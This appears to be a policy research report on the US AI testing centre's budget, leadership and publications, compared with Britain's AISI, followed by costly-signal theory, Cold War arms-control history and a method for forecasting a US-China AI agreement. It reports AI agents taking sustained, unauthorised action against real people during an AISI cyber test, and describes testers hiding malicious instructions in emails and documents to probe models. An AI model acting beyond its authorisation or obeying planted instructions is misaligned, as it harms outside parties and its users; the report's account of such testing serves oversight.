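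Commerce officials also said they expected to name a new director in the coming weeks, but the post was still vacant more than fifteen weeks later. The vacancy is better evidence than the explanation for Fall's departure because anyone can check it. It does not show that the administration wants the centre to fail, since the post may be hard to fill when candidates could earn far more at an AI company, particularly after what happened in April. Either way, a temporary head with another large agency to run will have less time to recruit specialists or defend the budget.

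Kratsios, the science adviser who in New Delhi rejected global governance of AI, told a House hearing in July that the centre could benefit from more resources. He said it needed to attract talented people for "tours of duty", or limited periods in government between private-sector jobs. These recruits could bring recent experience of building advanced models, but the centre would have to keep replacing them, and its testers might expect to work later for the companies whose models they were judging.

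### What the centre stopped publishing

In June the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models could do. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, attributes this to The Wall Street Journal. The centre has published several things since June, so ABC News went too far when it said in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research".

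CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most detailed of them. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released it on 16 June, and NIST published the assessment on 17 July. The centre's testers downloaded the model and ran it on servers they controlled. They concluded that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about as capable overall as a model OpenAI had released the previous December.

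The centre had built several of the tests itself. In one, models had to rewrite software in another programming language. In another, they worked as assistants in a simulated office, where testers hid malicious instructions in emails, documents and calendar entries to see whether the models would follow them. None of the publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. However, it answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models.

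The assessment also contained scores for American models. In a test of turning known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks, GLM-5.2 achieved 21% of the possible goals, compared with 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The centre had tested the American models without some of the public versions' filters, which suggests that the companies were still cooperating with it.

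Later in July the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, had launched the Kimi K3 model on 16 July and planned to let people download it by 27 July. The two institutes found that it trailed the leading American models, according to the AI Security Institute.

Since then the centre seems to have published guidance but no further assessments of named models. NIST's list of news in early December includes the centre's advice on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra help that AI gives someone attempting a task such as making a weapon. The centre is accepting comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

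The pattern fits a halt on reports about American models better than a halt on all research. Both July assessments covered Chinese models and found them behind American ones, a result the administration had no reason to hide. There may also be sound security reasons for keeping some results secret, since a detailed account of how well a model attacks browsers could help criminals choose their tools. But by August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, so the administration had not explained the reason even to them.

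Selective publication makes a missing report from the centre hard to interpret. If the centre had freely published results for every important model, a missing report might have been a warning. Under a general ban, it could mean that the model was safe, dangerous or untested.

### Two readings of the White House connection

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, around the time the centre's new director lost his job, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. On 8 November, the Associated Press, citing two former officials who did not want to be named, reported that officials at the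 centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that the White House will change or suppress findings that the AI industry dislikes. An informal arrangement makes this harder to detect, because no rule sets out who may alter a report and there may be no written record of who did. The administration's refusal to release key papers on its voluntary testing framework, which The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November, supports this concern. In September, the administration had made an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued to obtain information. Cairncross's office sent the refusal letter.

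Others think the arrangement could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. This is plausible, since the administration's framework for testing models before release gives the centre a role, and a warning about a dangerous model is of little use if it reaches the president's advisers after the release. Kratsios's support for more resources also fits this view.

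The two readings are compatible, since the centre could have more influence over the president while being less free to contradict him in public. Which effect matters more depends on the goal. A private warning that reaches the right person might do more than a published report to prevent an accident at an American company. But an international agreement would require other governments to trust American findings, and they would have less reason to do so if the White House could edit them.

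A published report that embarrassed an American company would be good evidence against the critics. A permanent director and a $28 million budget would support the claim that the White House wants a stronger centre, but would not show that it was independent.

### What each fact is evidence of

The July assessments are the best evidence of testing capacity because they show what the centre's staff could do with about $10 million a year. The budget request shows only what officials would like them to do later. Departures since July may have weakened the team, and the vacancy at the top is a concern. The small budget may understate what the United States can do. The centre's remit covers unclassified tests, and it works with the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies, which have far more money and do much of their work in secret.

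Testing GLM-5.2 was also easier than checking compliance with a treaty would be, because Z.ai had published the model, whereas inspectors would first have to find a forbidden one.

The halt in publication and the reliance on voluntary cooperation are better evidence of domestic policy than any of the institute's names. Stanciuc notes that Trump's executive order on new models asks developers to submit them for review but does not require it. The White House Accord is voluntary too. Together these suggest that the administration wants to know what advanced models can do but does not want to bind the companies that build them. Congress appears willing to go further, though it has not yet passed a law. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company might want a competent federal tester for safety, or because it would prefer one voluntary system to many compulsory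 state ones.

There is less evidence on willingness to make an international agreement, and most of it is unfavourable. The instruction to resist foreign regulation matters most, because it matches American diplomats' lobbying against new G20 oversight bodies. It dates from June 2025, before the dialogue with China, so it might be out of date. NIST left the instruction in place when it updated the page's terminology in autumn 2026, but whoever edited the page may have had no authority to change policy, so this is only mild evidence that the policy still stands. On its website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the White House says that the country is in a race and intends to win it.

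An administration that sees AI as a race could still want a narrow deal with its main rival to exchange warnings about accidents, and the centre has the skills for such an exchange. But an observer should not treat a larger budget for the centre as a step towards a deal, because Washington would have much the same use for the money if the talks with China collapsed.

These facts also result from decisions by different people, who may want different things. NIST's budget office wrote the request, Congress controls the money, the commerce secretary chooses the director, and the White House has been drawing the senior staff towards itself. Someone who assumes a single plan lies behind them will tend to explain away the facts that do not fit.

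### The British and American institutes compared

| | Britain's AISI | The American CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| **Yearly money** | £60 million planned for 2026/27 (about $80 million), plus an extra £120 million over an unstated period | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026, with $28 million requested for fiscal 2027 |
| **Leadership** | Directors in post | Acting head since July 2026 |
| **Place in government** | Cabinet Office | Commerce Department, with an informal line to the White House |
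| **Access to companies' models** | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| **Recent publications** | Model assessments, research and an account of an incident in its own tests | Guidance, with the latest known model assessments in July 2026 |
| **International role** | Coordinates the network of institutes and offers to help other countries | Belongs to the network but has instructions to resist foreign regulation |

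The funding gap is even wider as a share of GDP, because the American economy is more than seven times the size of Britain's. By that measure, Britain spends roughly sixty times as much on its institute as America does. Even if Congress approved the full $28 million, the American centre would have only about a third of AISI's existing budget, before counting Britain's extra money. America's other testing bodies narrow the gap, but outsiders cannot measure by how much.

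Funding does not explain why the two institutes have different purposes. In April, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, and that many governments wanted to learn from AISI (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). Doubling CAISI's budget would not give it a similar role unless the administration also changed its instructions.

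Both institutes are also close to their head of government. AISI sits in the department that supports the prime minister, and Burnham used its letter to promote his own plan, so worries about CAISSI's reporting line should extend to AISI. But AISI has continued to publish, even when the news reflected badly on it. It disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its own cyber tests. Such an admission does some damage to an institute's reputation, and an institute that published only what suited its government would have been tempted to withhold it. The American centre has published nothing comparable about itself or an American company since June. Other governments would therefore have more reason to believe the British testers in a dispute over an alleged treaty violation, even if the American testers were just as good.

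## Whether costly signals predicted earlier agreements

Whether people believe a signal is a separate question from whether it predicts the sender's behaviour, though researchers often treat them as one. For example, other governments could find Britain's testers more convincing than America's and still misjudge what Britain would do next. Most researchers have studied belief, because they can measure it with a survey. A forecaster mainly needs to know about behaviour, but belief matters too, since a government that distrusts a sincere rival is unlikely to sign an agreement with it.

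### Whether people believe costly signals

Historical crises are a poor guide to whether costly signals are believed, because those signals almost always arrive with other information. A leader who mobilises an army is usually making speeches as well, and nobody can tell which convinced the other side. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) avoided this problem with three controlled experiments on sunk costs, in which the senders' determination was set at random. Paying a sunk cost was a sign of determination, but it did not make receivers back off, although the senders had expected it to.

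Signalling theory assumes that both sides understand the exchange in the same way, but in this case they did not. A British minister who has just secured £120 million for AISI may likewise overestimate how much the funding impressed anyone in Beijing.

In *Rationalist Causes of War*, Quek (2013) compared signalling with other ways of preventing conflict, using ten experiments, the history of the wars between China and Japan, and all the international wars fought in East Asia in the twentieth century. He judged the historical evidence on costly signals inconclusive. He also tested three kinds of enforcement, or ways to stop a side from breaking a bargain later, and all three reduced conflict in both the experiments and the historical record. An AI treaty's penalties may therefore matter more than the signals that come before it, although Quek studied how wars start, not how governments negotiate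 treaties.

Experienced politicians might read signals better than ordinary experiment participants. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment that compared 89 current and former members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, with the public. Tied hands and sunk costs both made leaders and ordinary people think the sender was more resolved. This seems to contradict Quek's result, but his receivers had to act on the signal, whereas the politicians only gave an opinion of it. People may notice that a threat was costly and still decide to defy it.

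The politicians also differed a good deal in how credible they found a signal, depending on their general outlook on foreign policy but not on their military or political experience. There were only 89 politicians, so these comparisons rest on small groups. If the finding holds, an observer trying to predict how U.S. officials will interpret a Chinese gesture should find out which officials will judge it and what their outlook on foreign policy is.

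Tied hands work only if the other side realises that the sender would suffer for backing down. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, tested this with 1,404 Americans, who read about a foreign country in a dispute with the United States over a military base. The country's leader either threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, or made no threat. Participants guessed whether the country's people approved of how their leader had handled the dispute, and the empty threat lowered the approval they expected by 28.6 percentage points.

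The drop was about as large when the country was a dictatorship (30.0 points) as when it was a democracy (27.1). A threat also made both kinds of country seem more likely to attack, by similar amounts. If Americans think about promises in the same way, they may believe a public Chinese commitment on AI as readily as a democracy's, contrary to what one would expect from Fearon's 1994 model. But the participants judged an invented country, and few American officials would be as open-minded about a Chinese promise.

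In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and intrusive inspections, which a government rushing to build a bomb would have wanted to avoid. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments on how the American public interpreted such signals. People already had strong opinions, and the costly signals pushed them further apart, because those most likely to change their minds were the ones who needed the least reassurance.

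Suppose one official puts the chance that a rival is sincere at 50%, and another puts it at 20%. The rival then does something that warrants a likelihood ratio of 9. If both officials accept that ratio, their estimates rise to 90% and 69%, and the gap between them narrows from 30 points to 21. But if the second official suspects a trick and uses a ratio of 1.5, that official's estimate rises only to 27%, and the gap widens to 63 points, even though the rival's action was just as costly.

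### Whether the signals predict behaviour

Researchers can test prediction most directly in games, where they see both the signal and what the sender does afterwards. In a public goods game, players decide how much to put into a pot that benefits the whole group, and a selfish player does best by contributing nothing. In four studies with 1,440 Americans, Lang and colleagues found that players who chose to send a costly signal were more cooperative than those who didn't. The difference did not appear when the researchers assigned people to send the signal. Cooperative people were therefore more likely to choose the signal, but sending it did not make anyone more cooperative. Similarly, if a government invests in AI safety because its allies insist on it, observers may learn little from the investment about how cooperative that government is.

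Surprisingly, low-cost signals sorted the players better than high-cost ones. LEVYNA, a Czech research laboratory, reports something similar from three experiments with more than 2,200 people. Under time pressure, high-cost signals separated cooperative players from selfish ones more clearly, but they did not consistently predict who would cooperate later. When players had time to think, cooperative players tended to choose low-cost signals, which predicted later cooperation better.

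One possible reason is that high costs also deter sincere people, as Yoder argued about governments. The results do not show that cheap talk is credible, since even the low-cost signals cost something, but they suggest that an observer who ranks governments' sincerity by how much they have spent could get the order wrong.

The closest thing to a large test between real governments concerns promises to defend an ally. *Signaling Alliance Commitments* (Fuhrmann and Sechser, 2014) compared two ways a nuclear power can back another country. It can sign a formal alliance, which ties its hands because abandoning an ally would damage its reputation, or it can station nuclear weapons on the ally's territory, which sinks costs. The weapons are a good example of a signal because, as Quek notes, they are unlikely to change the outcome of a nuclear war.

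Fuhrmann and Sechser used data from 1950 to 2000 to study whether countries protected by a nuclear power were less likely to be attacked. In their 2014 summary for the London School of Economics, they count 23 publicly known nuclear deployments since 1945. Countries allied with a nuclear power did seem safer, but hosting its weapons, the costlier signal, had no further effect that they could detect.

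In *Strength in Signals*, Post (2014) found much the same pattern in displays of military force. Raising the sunk cost of a display did not change how the crisis ended, but the other side complied more often when the display tied the sender's hands at all. The study is only partly independent support, because Post wrote it as a master's thesis under Sechser's supervision.

The result on nuclear weapons may instead reflect where the weapons are placed. A nuclear power may station them where it thinks an attack is most likely, so the hosts could look no safer than other allies even if the weapons help. The study also measures what potential attackers did. When deterrence works, nobody finds out whether the protector would have fought, so even this evidence is more about whether attackers believed the protector than it first appears. None of these researchers studied whether signals led to a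 treaty. The best-known evidence on that question comes from the history of arms control.

### A new agency and a speech, 1961 to 1963

On 26 September 1961, President Kennedy signed a law creating the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Its staff would study disarmament, prepare American positions and help negotiate. The agency was a better signal by the purpose test than any of today's AI institutes, because a government that never expected to negotiate would have had little use for it. A later president also could not abolish it alone, because Congress had created it by statute.

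Almost everything else that month suggested that a treaty was unlikely. The Soviet Union had just ended an informal three-year pause in nuclear testing, and the United States had resumed underground tests eleven days before Kennedy signed the law. American tests in the atmosphere followed in April 1962, and the Cuban missile crisis came that October. For most of two years, anyone who took the agency as a sign of a coming treaty would have seemed naive.

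The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on verification. Their instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 the Americans were asking for seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three.

On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and announced that American, British and Soviet representatives would soon meet in Moscow to discuss a nuclear test ban. He also promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Eight weeks later, the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

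Kennedy's speech was the best public clue that a treaty was close, even though it was only words. He gave up little by promising to hold back from atmospheric tests, since the United States had finished a long series of them the previous autumn. But he spoke generously about an enemy less than eighteen months before an election, and he announced a meeting that people could verify. Khrushchev had privately agreed two days earlier to receive the Western envoys, so the speech partly reported a decision that both sides had already made.

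The Soviet response was also informative. The authorities let newspapers print the speech in full and soon stopped jamming the Voice of America, the US government's radio station. Neither step required much sacrifice, but a government that planned to keep portraying Kennedy as a warmonger would have avoided both.

The speech did not resolve the dispute over inspections. Negotiators avoided it by leaving underground tests out of the treaty, since each side could detect the remaining kinds from outside the other's territory. Britain and the United States had offered a similar limited ban in August 1962, and the Soviet Union had rejected it. By July 1963, the main change was that Khrushchev would accept it. Forecasters of an AI agreement might similarly watch for governments dropping limits they can't verify, which could bring a treaty closer but make it weaker.

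The new agency helped once the opportunity came. Its deputy director, Adrian Fisher, went to Moscow with the chief American negotiator, Averell Harriman. But the agency had existed through both the worst and best months of the dispute, so its existence could not have predicted when a treaty would come. It also survived into the 1980s, under a president who did not want a complete test ban.

### The Soviet testing pause, 1985 to 1987

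At the end of July 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev, who had led the Soviet Union since March, announced that it would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He invited the United States to join, and he extended the pause several times. The United States carried out more than twenty tests before the Soviet Union started again in February 1987. By then, Soviet weapons designers had lost eighteen months that they could not recover, while their American rivals kept working.

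The Reagan administration called the pause propaganda, with some grounds. It said the Soviet Union had stepped up its testing beforehand, which would have made a pause easier to sustain. Officials also remembered that the earlier pause had ended in 1961 when the Soviet Union began a large series of tests, which it had evidently prepared while talks were under way. If a government could do extra tests before and after a pause, an insincere leader would give up much less by pausing than it seemed.

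But the administration also wanted to keep testing. It was developing new warheads, and it held that the United States needed tests as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security. Reagan would probably have refused a test ban even if he had been sure that Gorbachev meant it, so his refusal doesn't prove that Washington misread the signal. Officials who don't want an agreement have good reason to describe the other side's offers as propaganda, whatever they privately believe.

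The Soviet Academy of Sciences took a less famous step during the pause that deserved more attention. In May 1986, it agreed to let the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. American scientists were recording there by July. Soviet governments had long treated foreign monitors as spies, and a government that planned to test in secret would have kept them out.

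Gorbachev turned out to be serious about inspection. In December 1987, he and Reagan signed a treaty that required both countries to destroy their intermediate-range missiles and allowed American inspectors into Soviet missile bases. Anyone who had dismissed his pause in nuclear testing as a stunt would have underestimated the chance of such a treaty.

The United States and the Soviet Union opened talks on nuclear testing in late 1987, but the talks did not produce a ban. In June 1990 the two governments agreed on how to verify a 1974 treaty that limited the size of underground explosions without forbidding them. An observer in 1985 could have judged Gorbachev's intentions correctly and still been wrong to expect a ban, because the United States also had to agree to it. Similarly, if China stopped training its largest AI models for a year, a forecaster would have to ask what the United States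 wanted before asking whether China was sincere.

### Gorbachev's troop cuts

On 7 December 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people, or about a tenth, within two years. It would remove 10,000 tanks from its forces in Europe and disband six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. He did not ask for anything in return.

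Gorbachev's speech itself sank no costs, since he could still have kept the troops where they were. But he had given numbers and a deadline, and American satellites could count tanks. The Soviet economy was also in trouble, so the government might have cut its army only to save money, but the details counted against that explanation. Gorbachev promised to withdraw units trained and equipped for assault river crossings, which an army would need to advance quickly into western Europe. He could also have saved money by disbanding infantry at home, while keeping the means of a surprise attack.

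Many Americans welcomed the announcement, but the incoming administration was wary. President George H. W. Bush ordered a long review of policy towards the Soviet Union. Two days after the inauguration, his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, suggested on television that Gorbachev might be trying to make trouble within the Western alliance.

The American public may be inclined to the same caution. *Quick on the Draw* describes a survey experiment in which a representative sample of Americans saw the mobilisation of a small part of a foreign army as a credible sign of aggression, but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. If officials share this bias, a government has to take much larger steps to look peaceful than to look threatening. American officials might then treat one new Chinese data centre as proof of a race and dismiss the closure of several.

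In this case, an agreement followed less than two years after Gorbachev's speech. Talks on conventional forces opened in Vienna in March 1989, and in November 1990 NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed a treaty that limited tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe and provided for inspections.

Gorbachev's cuts were good evidence of what he was willing to give up, and they may count as a success for costly signals. But diplomats had been working on the terms for the Vienna talks since early 1987, before the cuts were announced. Communist governments across eastern Europe fell in the autumn of 1989, and the new governments in Hungary and Czechoslovakia wanted Soviet troops out whatever the negotiators decided. Nobody can say how much later the treaty would have come without the cuts, or whether it would have come at all if eastern Europe had stayed as it was.

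### A monitoring system without its treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions of any size, opened for signature in September 1996. It can take effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and thirty years later it is still not in force. The US Senate voted it down in 1999, and China has signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

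The signatories started building the treaty's monitoring system anyway. They planned 321 stations and 16 laboratories around the world to detect explosions underground, in the oceans and in the air, and to test the air for radioactive material. Most are now working. The organisation that runs them, based in Vienna, spends roughly $130 million a year. Its stations detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017.

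Governments have paid this installment cost for decades, but their payments have been a poor guide to whether they would ratify. The United States, usually the largest contributor, has good reason to pay without ratifying, because the stations help it learn about other countries' tests whether or not the treaty is in force. The stations also provide data for tsunami warnings.

From 2001, the administration of George W. Bush, which opposed the treaty, kept paying for the monitoring stations but refused to pay for preparing on-site inspections. Inspectors can go to work only after the treaty takes effect, so that money would have been wasted without it. An observer who looked only at the total American contribution would have seen a fairly loyal supporter and missed that the administration wanted the data but not the treaty.

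Better monitoring did remove one objection to the treaty. In 1999, many senators argued that other countries could cheat without being caught. A 2012 report by the US National Academies found that the ability to detect nuclear tests had improved greatly since then, but the Senate has not voted on the treaty again. The AI institutes could likewise spend decades perfecting their joint tests without any treaty being adopted that uses them.

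Governments have nevertheless behaved much as the treaty requires. In the 25 years after 1998, North Korea was the only country known to have carried out a nuclear explosion. Most countries stopped testing even though the treaty has not taken effect, so signals that are good evidence of how governments will behave can be poor evidence that a treaty will take effect.

### What a fair sample would need

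How well the signals in these cases predicted agreements depends on what counts as an agreement and how long an observer waits for one.

| Signal | First relevant agreement | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| **Arms control agency, September 1961** | Partial test ban, August 1963 | 1 year 10 months |
| **Kennedy's speech, June 1963** | Partial test ban, August 1963 | 8 weeks |
| **Soviet testing pause, August 1985** | Rules for verifying a limit on test size, June 1990 | 4 years 10 months |
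| **Soviet troop cuts, December 1988** | Limits on conventional forces in Europe, November 1990 | 1 year 11 months |
| **Test-ban monitoring, from 1997** | None that brought the ban into force | More than 29 years so far |

An agreement followed three of the five signals within two years, and four within five years. The fourth was the Soviet pause in testing, which doesn't count if success requires a complete ban on testing.

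Choices like these can produce or remove a finding. In *Cheap Threats* (2016), Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argued that American military threats had become less effective because fighting had become less of a burden for the United States, so a threat no longer proved much. She found that 55% of threats succeeded during the Cold War and 25% afterwards. Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, pointed out that these figures come from 11 and 8 cases, respectively. A difference at least that large would turn up by chance about one time in five (p = 0.198).

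Sechser also disputed three of the successes. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles supposedly made a nuclear threat to China in 1953, but it may never have reached Beijing. After the United States bombed North Vietnam in December 1972, Hanoi signed almost the same terms it had accepted three months earlier. The third case was a naval deployment in 1970. Reclassifying all three cuts the Cold War success rate to 27%, and the difference disappears. Sechser argues that these cases are too ambiguous to support the theory, not that all three were failures.

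A researcher would need about 40 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 55% and 25%. The cases above are far fewer, and they are not independent. The agency and the speech came before the same treaty, Gorbachev was behind two of the other signals, and three of the five belong to a single long argument about nuclear testing.

People also remember these episodes partly because of how they ended. Few would still discuss Kennedy's speech if the Moscow talks had collapsed. In 1955 Eisenhower made a bolder offer, proposing that the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's military sites from the air. The Soviet Union rejected it, and governments did not sign a treaty on such flights until 1992.

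Studying only successful attempts at arms control can make costly signals look more predictive than they are. Suppose 20 of 100 attempts succeeded, and leaders sent costly signals before 16 of the successes and 40 of the failures. A historian who studied only the successes would find costly signals before 80% of them and might conclude that such signals work. But only 16 of the 56 attempts with costly signals succeeded, or 29%, compared with 20% of all attempts.

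Famous crises can also mislead in the opposite direction. Takei and colleagues explain that a government whose threats are very believable may get its way before any crisis begins. That success goes unrecorded, so historians are left with the disputes in which signals worked less well. Similarly, some agreements may have come so easily that nobody needed to make a dramatic gesture first.

A fair sample would start from a list of attempts chosen without regard to their results, such as every formal arms control proposal that one rival made to another after 1945. It would include attempts in which nobody sent a costly signal. Researchers would have to set the time limit and define what counts as an agreement in advance. The people judging how costly each signal was should see only what observers could have known at the time, and should not know how the attempt ended. The Toronto groups that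 score summit promises already do part of this by choosing the promises before they know which ones governments will keep.

There may have been too few separate attempts at arms control to fill such a list. Treaties on trade, fishing and pollution would add cases, but few of them dealt with a technology that either side thought could decide a war.

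## How much weight each observation deserves in a forecast

There have been too few attempts at arms control to measure how much each kind of signal should move a forecast of an AI agreement. Forecasters have to estimate the likelihood ratios themselves, and people who do this after reading the news tend to find that the news confirms what they already believed. They can guard against this by first defining the event and its deadline, then choosing a base rate, then writing down how likely each observation would be with and without a coming agreement, and only then updating.

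### The event and the deadline

In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). A forecast question that asked only whether the United States would join an international agreement on AI that year would have resolved yes, even though the pact grew out of the rivalry that makes a substantive agreement so difficult. A safer question is whether the United States and China will both be parties to a substantive agreement by the end of 2028.

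Forecasters should also settle borderline cases before anyone has a record to defend. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* treated the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear decisions as an agreement and a big victory for Biden. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that it was not a formal agreement. The statement would fail the definition here in any case, because neither country could check the other's compliance.

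*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would clearly count. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, restrict dangerous research and verify that members complied. But if both presidents signed such a treaty in 2028 and the Senate had not approved it by December, the United States would not yet be a party and the answer would still be no. A forecaster who thinks that is too strict should change the question now.

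### Choosing a base rate

The atomic bomb gives one rough starting point. Eighteen years passed between the bombing of Hiroshima and the partial test ban, the first treaty in which the rival nuclear powers limited their weapons programmes. One success in eighteen years suggests a 5–6% chance a year, or about 11% by the end of 2028. That is probably too high, because it is based on a technology that the rivals did eventually agree to limit. The United States, Russia and China have had offensive cyber weapons for decades without any treaty to limit them.

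Public forecasts are another starting point. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, and Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)*, a play-money prediction market, both have several questions on the subject, but the questions' wording differs in important ways.

| Question | Forecast | Date of forecast | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| "US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029?" (Metaculus) | 9% | June 2026 | 144 |
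| "US-China AGI-limiting treaty signed before 2030?" (Metaculus) | 5% | June 2026 | 110 |
| Whether both countries will "be party to any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development" in 2030 (Metaculus) | 16% | August 2025 | 22 |
| Whether both countries will sign an agreement by the end of 2026 "restricting frontier AI research to mitigate extinction risks" (Manifold) | 6% | March 2026 | Very few |

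The question with the 2030 deadline has a lower forecast than the one with the 2029 deadline, which could not be right if both described the same event. The 2030 question requires a treaty that limits artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. The 2029 question requires only an agreement that limits frontier development. The 16% forecast is higher partly because a treaty could satisfy that question by monitoring AI without limiting it.

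The event in the 9% question is the closest to a substantive agreement, but the question's title doesn't settle whether an unverifiable promise would count. The forecast also dates from June. If the 9% was spread evenly over the time then left, and nothing relevant has happened since, it should have fallen to about 7.4% by early December because the deadline is closer. Manifold's 6% should now be close to zero, since less than four weeks remain.

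Specialists were also doubtful just before Trump and Xi met in September. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, expected little agreement. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping deal to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks. The incident channel the two governments then announced fits both judgments.

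Starting figures of 5% and 8% are therefore both defensible for the end of 2028. A public forecast already reflects the news up to its date. The people who gave 9% in June knew that Trump and Xi had discussed AI in Beijing in May, so a forecaster who starts from their number should not count that meeting again.

### What makes evidence diagnostic

Intelligence analysts have long had to judge ambiguous evidence about foreign governments. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) collected articles he wrote for the CIA about the mistakes analysts make. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he recommends listing all the plausible explanations and asking how well each piece of evidence fits every one of them. Analysts more often start with the explanation they favour and look for support.

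Heuer calls evidence diagnostic if it helps decide between explanations. A high temperature shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness, because so many illnesses cause a fever. The likelihood ratio measures how diagnostic a piece of evidence is.

Heuer gives an example from 1993, when the United States bombed the headquarters of Iraq's intelligence service and analysts had to judge whether Iraq would retaliate. Saddam Hussein had said publicly that it would not. Heuer marked this statement as consistent with every hypothesis, because a leader planning an attack would have said the same. An instruction to Iraqi embassies to tighten security was more useful, because Iraq had less reason to give it if it planned to do nothing.

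For AI, "no agreement" covers at least two very different futures. Washington and Beijing could keep talking without ever accepting limits, or the talks could break down.

| Observation | If a substantive agreement is coming | If talks continue without limits | If talks break down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders call for safe AI | Very likely | Very likely | Likely |
| Both governments name the officials who run the incident channel | Likely | Likely | Unlikely |
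| Engineers from both countries test the same model | Likely | Less likely than not | Very unlikely |
| Each country lets the other inspect a data centre | Possible | Unlikely | Very unlikely |

If the two sides named officials for the talks, that would be good evidence that the talks had not broken down but poor evidence of a coming agreement, because talks that produce no agreement need officials too. Brookings similarly distinguishes a dialogue in which the two sides compare risks and methods from a negotiation. A forecaster who considers only agreement and hostility as possible outcomes will read too much into every sign of civil relations.

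Heuer also advises analysts to try to disprove explanations instead of collecting support for them. The best explanation is usually the one with the least evidence against it, because even a wrong one may have many facts in its favour.

### An illustrative forecast

All the percentages in this example are invented, except those calculated from the others. The forecaster starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and estimates how likely each of four observations is by the end of 2027. The "average change" is how far the forecaster should expect the forecast to move, up or down, on learning whether each observation occurred.

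| Observation | Chance if an agreement is coming | Chance if not | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General communiqué on AI cooperation | 60% | 50% | 5.9% | 4.0% | 1.0 points |
| Appropriated money for joint verification | 30% | 15% | 9.5% | 4.2% | 1.4 points |
| Agreed trial of inspections | 25% | 5% | 20.8% | 4.0% | 1.9 points |
| Joint test of an AI model | 60% | 20% | 13.6% | 2.6% | 3.8 points |

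The communiqué has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 (60% divided by 50%). A forecast of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. The communiqué changes those odds to 1.2 to 19, which raises the forecast only to about 6%. The money has a ratio of 2 and would raise the same 5% to about 9.5%. The inspection trial has a ratio of 5 and would raise it to about 21%.

If a communiqué, public money and an agreed inspection trial all came about and were independent, the forecaster could multiply their ratios to get 12. The odds of an agreement by the deadline would then be 12 to 19, or about 39%. An agreement would still be less likely than not because it started out so unlikely.

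The observations are independent if, once we know whether an agreement is coming, seeing one doesn't make the others more likely. That is doubtful here, because a government that had already paid for joint verification would be readier to hold a trial, whether or not a treaty followed. If the trial's ratio falls to 3 once the money is known, the combined ratio is 7.2 and the forecast is 27%. If, in addition, the communiqué only announced the other two, it adds no information and the forecast is 24%.

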